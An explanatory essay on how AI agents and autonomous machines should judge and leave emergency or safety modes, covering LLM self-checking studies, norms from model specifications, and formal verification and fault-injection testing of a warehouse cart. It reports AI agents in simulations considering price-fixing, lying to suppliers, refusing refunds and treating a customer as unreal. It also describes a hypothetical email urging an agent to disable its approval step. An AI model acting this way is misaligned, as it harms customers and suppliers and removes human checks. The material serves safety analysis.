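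The setting may explain some of the difference. When Barkett and colleagues had two copies of the model discuss the decision as equals for three rounds, 99.2% of the discussions ended in escalation. With one copy in charge and the other advising, 46.2% did. They also had the model play an executive who had supported the failing division for 20 years and was going through a divorce, and it allocated 68.95% of the money to that division. That figure is weak evidence of irrationality, because the executive also owned stock options tied to the division, which gave the executive a selfish reason to support it.

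The discussion between equals is the more worrying result for emergencies. A designer might add a second agent as a check and get two agents that talk each other into continuing. The check would be safer if the second agent recorded its verdict before seeing the first one's. But the study tested one model making business decisions, so the 99.2% may not apply to other models or to safety alarms.

None of these experiments on leniency and commitment tested the models that now lead Vending-Bench 2. Those models clearly manage long tasks better, but it is unknown whether they judge their own earlier actions more strictly.

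### Five remedies compared

| Remedy | Main evidence | Cost | Faults it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check with a tool | Inventory checks in Vending-Bench; gains from outside feedback | A tool call and some time, if a suitable tool exists | A faulty tool, a check at the wrong time, a misread result |
| Fresh context without the verdict | AUROC of 0.99 against 0.89 and 0.92 | Reading the evidence again; loss of useful background | The model's gaps in knowledge; badly chosen evidence |
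| A different model | Less leniency towards another model's actions | A second model, with access to the same data | Errors common to both models; false input |
| Refuting evidence first | Indirect: the effect of "Wait" | A longer answer and sometimes an extra test | All the model's own faults, if it never runs the test |
| Reinforcement learning | Second attempts that improve on the first | Retraining on tasks with known answers | False input; alarms unlike those in training |

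A tool-based check is the only one of the five that brings in new information about the world. It would have ended Haiku's dispute on the day of the delivery. But the agent has to choose to make the check at the right time. A program outside the model can force the check, for example by blocking a second complaint to a supplier until the agent has read the inventory again. This rule requires one tool call per complaint and works regardless of what the agent believes about the supplier.

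A fresh context removes the earlier verdict but keeps the same model. It should include the evidence without the conclusion. For Haiku, that would mean the order, the promised date, the time of the inventory check and the current time, followed by a question about what might explain them. A program should copy the original tool results, because the first agent may leave the time of the check out of a summary if it seemed unimportant. Khullar and colleagues give good evidence that a fresh context makes a model a stricter judge, but Tsui's figure of 4.3% to 10.8% suggests that it cannot repair most mistakes that come from the model's own limits.

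Using a different model should help with those limits if the two models have different weaknesses, but models often share weaknesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. And if two checkers disagree, the system can't tell which one is wrong, because identifying one faulty checker takes at least three.

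A second model may add little to the cost. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a simulated year of running a business cost $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which scored 93% as high. If Sol checked Astra's work and used as much text as it does when running the business, it would raise the cost by about 13%. But the two models come from the same company and generation, so a model from another developer would probably be a better checker.

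Asking for refuting evidence first means that the agent must state what would show its alarm to be false before it argues that the alarm is true. Psychologists have had some success with similar instructions for people. For language models, the nearest evidence is the effect of "Wait", which interrupts a mistaken answer but doesn't ask for evidence. The remedy takes little effort, and it works best when the agent writes its answer at the time of the declaration, before it has spent weeks defending the alarm. If the agent writes that finding "the goods are in storage" would prove it wrong, it has also identified which tool to use, but the exercise helps only if it then runs that check.

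### Training models to correct themselves

SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good results, to train a model to improve its own answers. The model answers each problem twice. Rewarding only correct answers tends to teach it to give its best answer first and then repeat it. SCoRe therefore starts by improving the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the model would have written before this training. It then trains both attempts, with a bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

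The results on a set of mathematics problems, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, were as follows:

| | Before training | After SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt correct | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Second attempt correct | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answers put right | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Right answers spoiled | 15.8% | 1.4% |

The last two rows give shares of all problems. A second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 percentage points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from keeping more right answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. Such training therefore helps a system that has raised a correct alarm more than one that has raised a false alarm.

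In later methods, the model checks its own work as part of answering. DeepSeek-R1 (2025), a reasoning model trained with rewards mainly for correct final answers, began to go back over its reasoning within a single response. PAG (Policy as Generative Verifier, 2025) trains a model to judge its first answer and revise it only if it finds an error. Similarly, an autonomous system should re-check an emergency before ending its safety mode.

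All of this training depends on problems whose answers a computer can check. Outside a simulation, the question of whether an emergency has ended rarely has such an answer, and rewarding a model for returning to work quickly could teach it to conclude that every emergency is over. Skill at checking calculations may not carry over to checking emergencies either, since Khullar and colleagues found that reasoning models were lenient too.

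### When somebody else claims an emergency

An agent can also receive a false alarm from outside. Suppose an agent that manages a company's files gets an email saying that an attacker is deleting the backups and that the agent must switch off the approval step to save them. The model receives this email as text, just as it would receive a genuine warning from a monitoring program. If the agent acts on the email, it gives itself a permissive override based only on a stranger's claim.

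The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to build weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Under the constitution, the model should keep to these prohibitions even when an argument for breaking them seems compelling, including an argument it produced itself. It may grant that the argument is interesting and still decline. Refusing never violates a prohibition, so no emergency can force the model to break one. The model should also be sceptical of claims of urgency or special authority, and treat them as a possible reason to report a concern.

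OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, relies more on where a message comes from. Text in emails, web pages and tool results has no authority by default, so the model should treat instructions in it as information. The email about the backups could give the agent a reason to check them, but could not authorise it to switch off the approval step. The document also says that a model should not act directly to benefit humanity unless told to, which rules out the common argument that an exception is justified because it would benefit humanity.

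A model can follow either set of norms and still respond to emergencies. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should point people to emergency services or give basic safety information when life is at risk, even if the business using it has restricted it to other topics. Anyone can trigger this small permissive override by claiming to be in danger, but it is reasonable because a false claim does almost no harm. By contrast, switching off the approval step could be disastrous if the email about the backups is false. The agent can instead make an extra copy of the backups, if its permissions allow, and call an administrator. Both steps would help in a real attack and do little harm if the email is false.

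Outside the absolute prohibitions, both documents leave much to the model's judgement, and models can argue themselves into exceptions there. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 ruled out fixing prices with competitors as unethical and illegal, "even in a simulation". Later in the run, it considered such an agreement, calling it "market stabilization". It also reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customer was only part of the simulation. Anthropic's constitution warns against this last kind of reasoning in particular, and asks the model to take special care before concluding that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard does not apply.

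Behavior has improved somewhat since. Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six of its games against other agents, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected them about 30 times and never took part. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. The games were few and simulated, but they show that a written norm can fail within a single run. Permission for actions that could do serious harm should depend on a live check outside the model.

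### Withdrawing a correct alarm under pressure

A model can resist persuasion so strongly that it won't accept that its own alarm was false, or so weakly that it gives way to anyone who objects. In the FlipFlop experiment (2023), Laban and colleagues asked ten models questions and then challenged their answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?", which contained no new evidence. The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

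Suppose an agent raises 1,000 alarms, 700 of them correct, and its user questions every one. If the agent withdraws 80% of the false alarms and 40% of the correct ones, it removes 240 false alarms and loses 280 correct ones. These numbers are invented, but they show that a model can be more likely to withdraw a false alarm than a correct one and still do more harm than good by withdrawing alarms when questioned.

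The same model can hold on to its first answer too firmly and also give in too easily to contradiction. Kumaran and colleagues (2025) had models including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 answer a question, receive advice and answer again, with the first answer either visible or hidden. The models changed their answers less often when they could see the first one. They also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their first answer, compared with advice that agreed with it. An agent like this might ignore an inventory report that shows its alarm is false, and then drop a correct alarm because a user sounds annoyed.

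A challenge should therefore prompt the agent to check again, but the challenge itself should not count as evidence. If the user adds a fact, such as that the delivery was due in the afternoon, the agent can test it. If the user only repeats the objection, the agent has no more reason to change its verdict after the fifth time than after the first. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly says, in discussing flattery, that the facts in an answer should not depend on how someone phrases the question.

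The user may still have the right to end the safety mode. Suppose the agent has refused to delete a database because it appears to hold live customer records, and the administrator tells it to go ahead. If the administrator has that authority, the agent can reasonably comply, but it should record that the evidence still points to live records and that the administrator ordered the deletion. If it instead records that the database was only a test copy, whoever investigates the lost records will find no sign that the alarm was justified.

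## Testing the exit logic and judging the evidence for it

An assessor who has to approve the warehouse cart needs more than a promise that it leaves its safety mode correctly. The promise has to become a set of rules that a test can show the cart breaking. Four rules cover most of what can go wrong:

| Rule | In plain words | In temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The cart never leaves its safety mode without valid evidence that the hazard has gone | G(exit → evidence) |
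| Deadline | Once the evidence clears the hazard, the cart leaves within ten seconds | G(cleared → F[0,10 s] exit) |
| Switch limit | The cart changes mode at most five times in any ten minutes | G(switches in the last 10 min ≤ 5) |
| Authority | Nobody without current authority can end the safety mode | G(exit → authorised) |

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about behaviour over time. G means "at every moment", F[0,10 s] means "at some moment in the next ten seconds", and the arrow means "if … then". Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, use the same form as the deadline rule. As far as they know, earlier work on Simplex enforced only rules about what must always be true, which a cart that stays stopped forever can obey.

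The cart must always be free to stop, so it can keep to the switch limit only by refusing to leave its safety mode. Entries and exits alternate, so two exits in ten minutes allow at most three entries, for a total of five switches. The cart should therefore refuse a third exit within ten minutes and call an operator. A dwell time is a much weaker limit. With its dwell time of 12.45 seconds, the delivery robot in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* could still leave its safety mode nearly 50 times in ten minutes.

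### When the evidence and deadline rules conflict

Suppose the cart's camera and lidar both show a clear aisle at 14:03:00, and the cart asks the fleet server for a route before it moves off. At 14:03:04, the camera fails. The deadline rule requires the cart to leave by 14:03:10, but the evidence rule forbids it to leave without valid evidence. If the route has not arrived before the camera fails, the cart cannot obey both. An escalation state resolves the conflict:

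| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The cart detects a hazard | Stopped |
| Stopped | The evidence clears the hazard | Leaving |
| Stopped | Two minutes pass | Escalated |
| Leaving | The route arrives while the evidence and authority still hold | Normal |
| Leaving | Ten seconds pass | Escalated |
| Escalated | An authorised operator supplies fresh evidence | Normal |

The deadline rule becomes G(cleared → F[0,10 s] (exit ∨ escalated)), where ∨ means "or". In the example, the cart calls an operator at 14:03:10 and stays where it is, which satisfies both rules.

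Under this version, a cart could wait forever without breaking a rule, because the ten seconds never start if the camera fails before the evidence shows that the hazard has passed. The assessor should ask for a second deadline that runs from the declaration and that the cart needs only a working clock to meet: G(declared → F[0,130 s] (exit ∨ escalated)). The 130 seconds are the two minutes allowed in Stopped plus the ten seconds allowed in Leaving.

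A cart that escalates to a person can still overstay in safety mode, because it may wait all weekend for an answer. The assessor should ask who answers these calls and how quickly. If a site lets an operator order the cart to move without fresh evidence, it should state that exception in its evidence rule and count those exits separately in its log.

### What a proof covers

A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule. The cart's six transitions are easy to check by hand, but mode logic in real systems is harder to check because it often runs in several programs at once, and errors can depend on the order of their messages.

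In *Offline Runtime Verification of Safety Requirements using CSP*, Luckcuck (2021) found such an error in the safety design for MASCOT 6, an upgrade to the remotely operated arms used inside the JET fusion reactor. The operator holds a pair of control arms, which could hit them if the arms moved too fast. The speed limit in autonomous mode is half the limit in hands-on mode. One part of the safety system sets the mode according to a foot pedal, and another checks the speed. If the arms broke the autonomous limit, pressing the pedal could change the mode, and with it the limit, before the system reached its safe state. The model had only 321 states, but the error occurred only if the arms broke the limit before the pedal was pressed. The MASCOT team confirmed the error, and Luckcuck changed the model so that the speed check came first.

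Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, checked a much larger model of a car with four degraded modes, ranging from a detour to a repair shop to an emergency stop. After more than ten days, the checker found a deadlock in an early version. Diagnostic messages had filled the network when a controller needed it to change the mode. The deadlock appeared when the network could hold three waiting messages, but the model passed every check with room for only one or two. The assessor should therefore compare the model's settings with those of the real machine.

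The final model had over a billion states and met all five of Fu and colleagues' safety requirements, but none of those requirements covers a return to normal driving. The model also has no intermittent faults, because every fault in it is permanent and always detected. It therefore provides good evidence about how the car enters its degraded modes, but almost none about how a car should leave them.

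A model checker usually treats "evidence" as a value that is either true or false. It can prove that the cart never leaves safety mode while the value is false, but it can't prove that a true value means the aisle is clear. A frozen camera could therefore cause a premature exit even if the proof is correct.

Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center include the machine's motion in their proofs. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) verified the Simplex architecture with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. They then added a return to the main controller in a paper on drones, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*.

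To prove that such a system stays safe, the designer has to show that it starts in a safe state and that the main controller cannot make it unsafe before the next check. If that check fails, the fallback controller must be able to keep the system safe from there. Whenever the fallback controller returns control, the system must be in a state that does not trigger the entry test. The designer does not need to know how the main controller works, apart from limits such as its top speed.

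Slagel and colleagues have a separate rule for showing that the main controller regains control. It proves only that at least one possible run leads back, and it sets no time limit. The rule cannot establish the deadline, because a cart that might return or might wait forever would pass. Slagel and colleagues plan to use a richer logic for such questions.

A model can also satisfy a deadline only because its time stops advancing. Suppose one mode hands over when a reading is at least 5, and the other hands back when it is at most 5. At exactly 5, the model can switch infinitely often in zero time, so it never reaches the deadline and can't miss it. Maderbacher and colleagues added a check for such loops, and hysteresis would also prevent this one.

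The NASA proofs also showed that the time between checks has a limit. Suppose a vehicle starts at rest, must stop within 8 metres, and can accelerate or brake at 2 metres per second squared. Slagel and colleagues' formula gives a maximum interval of √(8/2), or two seconds. In that time the vehicle can cover 4 metres and reach 4 metres per second, and it needs the other 4 metres to stop. If the monitor checked every three seconds, the vehicle could travel 9 metres before the first check.

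The assessor should ask for the proof files as well as the published paper. With *d* as the available distance, *A* as the acceleration and *τ* as the interval, the 2024 paper lets the main controller continue up to a distance of

(√(*Ad*) − *τ*)²/2.

This formula subtracts a time from a speed, so it is probably a misprint. In the example, it gives 2 metres. A vehicle that had accelerated as hard as it could up to that point could be 11.7 metres from the start two seconds later, well past the limit.

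Even a correct proof applies to the real machine only as far as its description of that machine is accurate. Jäger and colleagues note the same limit for switching conditions worked out in advance.

### Replaying logs against the model

Engineers can use a model of the mode logic to check what a machine did. Luckcuck's program, VARANUS, translates logged events into the terms of the model and checks whether the model allows that sequence. MASCOT 6 was still in development, so Luckcuck tested VARANUS on sequences constructed from earlier logs and staff accounts. The results are evidence about the method, but not about how the finished robot behaves.

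In two scenarios, the arms broke the speed limit and carried on, and the program rejected the sequences after 84 and 66 events. Other scenarios included a stop, a reset and a restart. Checking 1,001 events took 0.31 seconds, and checking 100,001 took about 21 seconds. Live monitoring was too slow because the program rechecked the whole sequence after every new event. Checking one scenario live took 6.8 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds from a file.

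Replaying the cart's log could reveal an exit made without evidence, a missed deadline or a release by someone whose authority had expired. The log would need to include each reading with its time and source, and the name of whoever authorised the exit. But a replay cannot detect a false "clear" reading if the log contains no other reading to check it against.

### A fault-injection plan

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose to see how a system responds. Mode changes are a good time to do this. *Avis* (Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2021) made sensors fail as two drone control programs, ArduPilot and PX4, moved between modes. It found ten previously unknown bugs that led to unsafe conditions, and it found unsafe conditions 2.4 times as fast as the leading alternative.

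A plan for the cart might include these faults:

| Fault | How the tester causes it | What the cart should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck sensor | Freeze the camera on a picture of the empty aisle | Point the camera at a shelf, notice the fault, and use other evidence or escalate |
| Intermittent sensor | Make the lidar miss the object in some scans | Count every reading, and stop relying on the lidar if the fault continues |
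| Delayed sensor | Deliver camera images five seconds late | Reject them based on when the camera took them |
| Shared fault | Make one program report "clear" for all the cart's sensors | Stay stopped until a source outside that program confirms it |
| Returning hazard | Send a person into the aisle half a second after the exit | Stop at once and record a relapse |
| Lost contact with the operator | Cut the radio after the cart escalates | Stay stopped, keep calling and sound the horn |
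| Restart in safety mode | Cut the power while the cart is stopped | Start again in safety mode, keep the record and the count of exits, and take fresh readings |

A permissive override needs a different response to the last two faults. Lost contact must not extend the permission, and a restart must cancel it, but the machine should still be allowed to get out safely.

The tester should cause each fault while the cart is stopped, while it is leaving and just after it has left. Each test should run once with the object in place and once with it gone, because a cart that never moved would pass every test with the object in place. Apart from the returning hazard, which has its own timing, there are six faults to test at three moments, with and without the object, which makes 36 cases. Testing every pair of these faults at every combination of moments, again with and without the object, adds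 270. Pairs are worth testing because one fault can hide another. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a monitor detects a faulty sensor but fails before reporting the fault.

No cart can pass every version of the shared-fault test, because it will leave safety mode if the outside source is wrong too. The designer should list the shared faults that the cart cannot detect and give evidence that they are rare. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of preliminary NASA recommendations, recommends similar independence, so that conditions that cause the main system to fail do not also disable the monitor or the fallback function. For delayed sensors, the assessor needs a stated limit on how old a reading may be. The ASTM (2021) standard on run-time assurance includes an example of a timing and latency requirement.

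### Which results to report

Companies often report availability, the share of time a machine is ready for normal work. This figure can make a dangerous design look better than a safe one.

Suppose a cart has 1,000 emergencies, one per hour. In 900 of them, a person walks away after 20 seconds. In the other 100, a box stays for ten minutes until someone removes it. One design leaves its safety mode on a timer after 30 seconds, while the other waits for evidence and leaves 20 seconds after the hazard has gone. Counting only the first exit in each emergency, the results are:

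| | Timer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Average overstay when a person was in the way | 10 s | 20 s |
| Premature exits | 100 | 0 |

The timer scores better on availability and overstay, but it sends the cart towards a box 100 times, so reporting only those two measures would be misleading. Reporting only premature exits would be just as misleading, because a cart that never left its safety mode would have none.

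An assessor should therefore ask for at least four measures:

- **Premature exits**, as a share of the emergencies in which the cart had a chance to leave too early.
- **Overstay time**, including the longest cases and those that only an operator ended. An average can hide a cart that waited all weekend.
- **Switches**, per hour and in the worst ten minutes.
- **Relapses**, as the share of returns after which the cart declares the same emergency again within a set time, such as five minutes.

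Counting relapses is not a reliable way to count premature exits. Someone may walk back into an aisle that was clear when safety mode ended, which causes a relapse even though the exit was correct. A premature exit may cause no relapse if the person happens to step aside just as the cart moves. To count premature exits, the tester needs to know independently whether the hazard was still there when safety mode ended.

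### How many trials are enough

Suppose the assessor wants to show that the premature-exit rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no premature exits in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a cart with a rate of 1 in 10,000 must have at most a 5% chance of getting through the trials without one:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956.

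The assessor therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a premature exit. Dividing 3 by the rate gives this estimate. If the plan allows one premature exit, the number rises to about 47,000.

At five minutes per trial, one cart would need 104 days of nonstop testing to complete 30,000 trials. Even then, the target may be too lenient, because a fleet with 1,000 emergencies a day and a premature exit rate of 1 in 10,000 would have one premature exit every ten days on average.

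The trials also have to be independent. If the tester sets up 100 scenes and repeats each one 300 times, the cart may behave almost identically in every repeat of a scene. In the worst case, this gives no more information than 100 trials, which can only show that the rate is below about 3%.

Trials must also represent the emergencies that the cart will face. If 1% of those emergencies involve glare, a representative set of 30,000 trials contains about 300 with glare. No failures in those 300 would show only that the failure rate in glare is below about 1%. Trials without glass doors give no evidence about how the exit logic performs around them, no matter how many are run. Simulation makes it practical to run many trials, but its results depend on how well it reproduces sensor faults.

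The assessor should see every series of trials, including the ones that failed. Otherwise, a developer could restart the count after each failure and report only the first clean series, which repeats the mistake of checking until one check passes. A repair is a good reason to restart the count, but the record should show what changed.

### What operating logs can add

Operating logs show how often emergencies happen, how long they last and how quickly operators answer. They can also show that the trials left out a common situation. If half the stops in service happen near the loading door, but no trials took place there, the 30,000 trial results are less useful than they seemed.

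Logs are weaker evidence about rare combinations of faults. Suppose a premature exit requires two independent faults, each present in 1 emergency in 1,000. They occur together in one emergency in a million. A log of 100,000 emergencies has about a 90% chance of containing no such case, but a tester can create one in an afternoon. The flaw behind the Qantas flight 72 accident had gone undetected through millions of flight hours.

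A log may also record a premature exit as a success. If the cart's camera missed a person who then stepped aside, the log will show a clear aisle and an uneventful return. Comparing a random sample of exits with an independent record can reveal such cases. Video from a ceiling camera would work, provided it doesn't share the cart's blind spots. If 300 randomly chosen exits include no premature ones, the share of premature exits is probably below 1%.

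### What an assessor should ask for

For civil aviation, Brat and Pai recommend keeping traditional development checks on the main controller, even when a fallback controller can catch its mistakes. They report that the ASTM standard, by contrast, supports using run-time assurance with functions that have not been through those checks. Brat and Pai's approach is safer for a system that ends its own emergencies, because the main controller takes over again each time the system leaves safety mode. But they acknowledge that their recommendations are incomplete, including on complex mode-switching rules that could defeat the monitor and the fallback.

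The assessor should ask for:

- the four exit rules, with their time limits, exceptions and the people who may end the safety mode;
- the model and proof files, with every assumption about sensors, faults, speeds and timing;
- a list of everything that the main controller, monitor, sensors and fallback controller share;
- evidence that the fallback controller works from every state in which it may have to take over;
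- the result of every fault-injection case, with the hazard present and with it gone;
- the number of trials, how the testers chose them, the software version and any failed series;
- premature exits, overstay times, switches and relapses for each type of hazard;
- operating logs detailed enough to replay, and an independent check of a random sample of exits;
- records of how quickly operators answered escalations, and what the system did when nobody answered;
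- a list of the tests that the developer will repeat after a change to the software, sensors or place of use.
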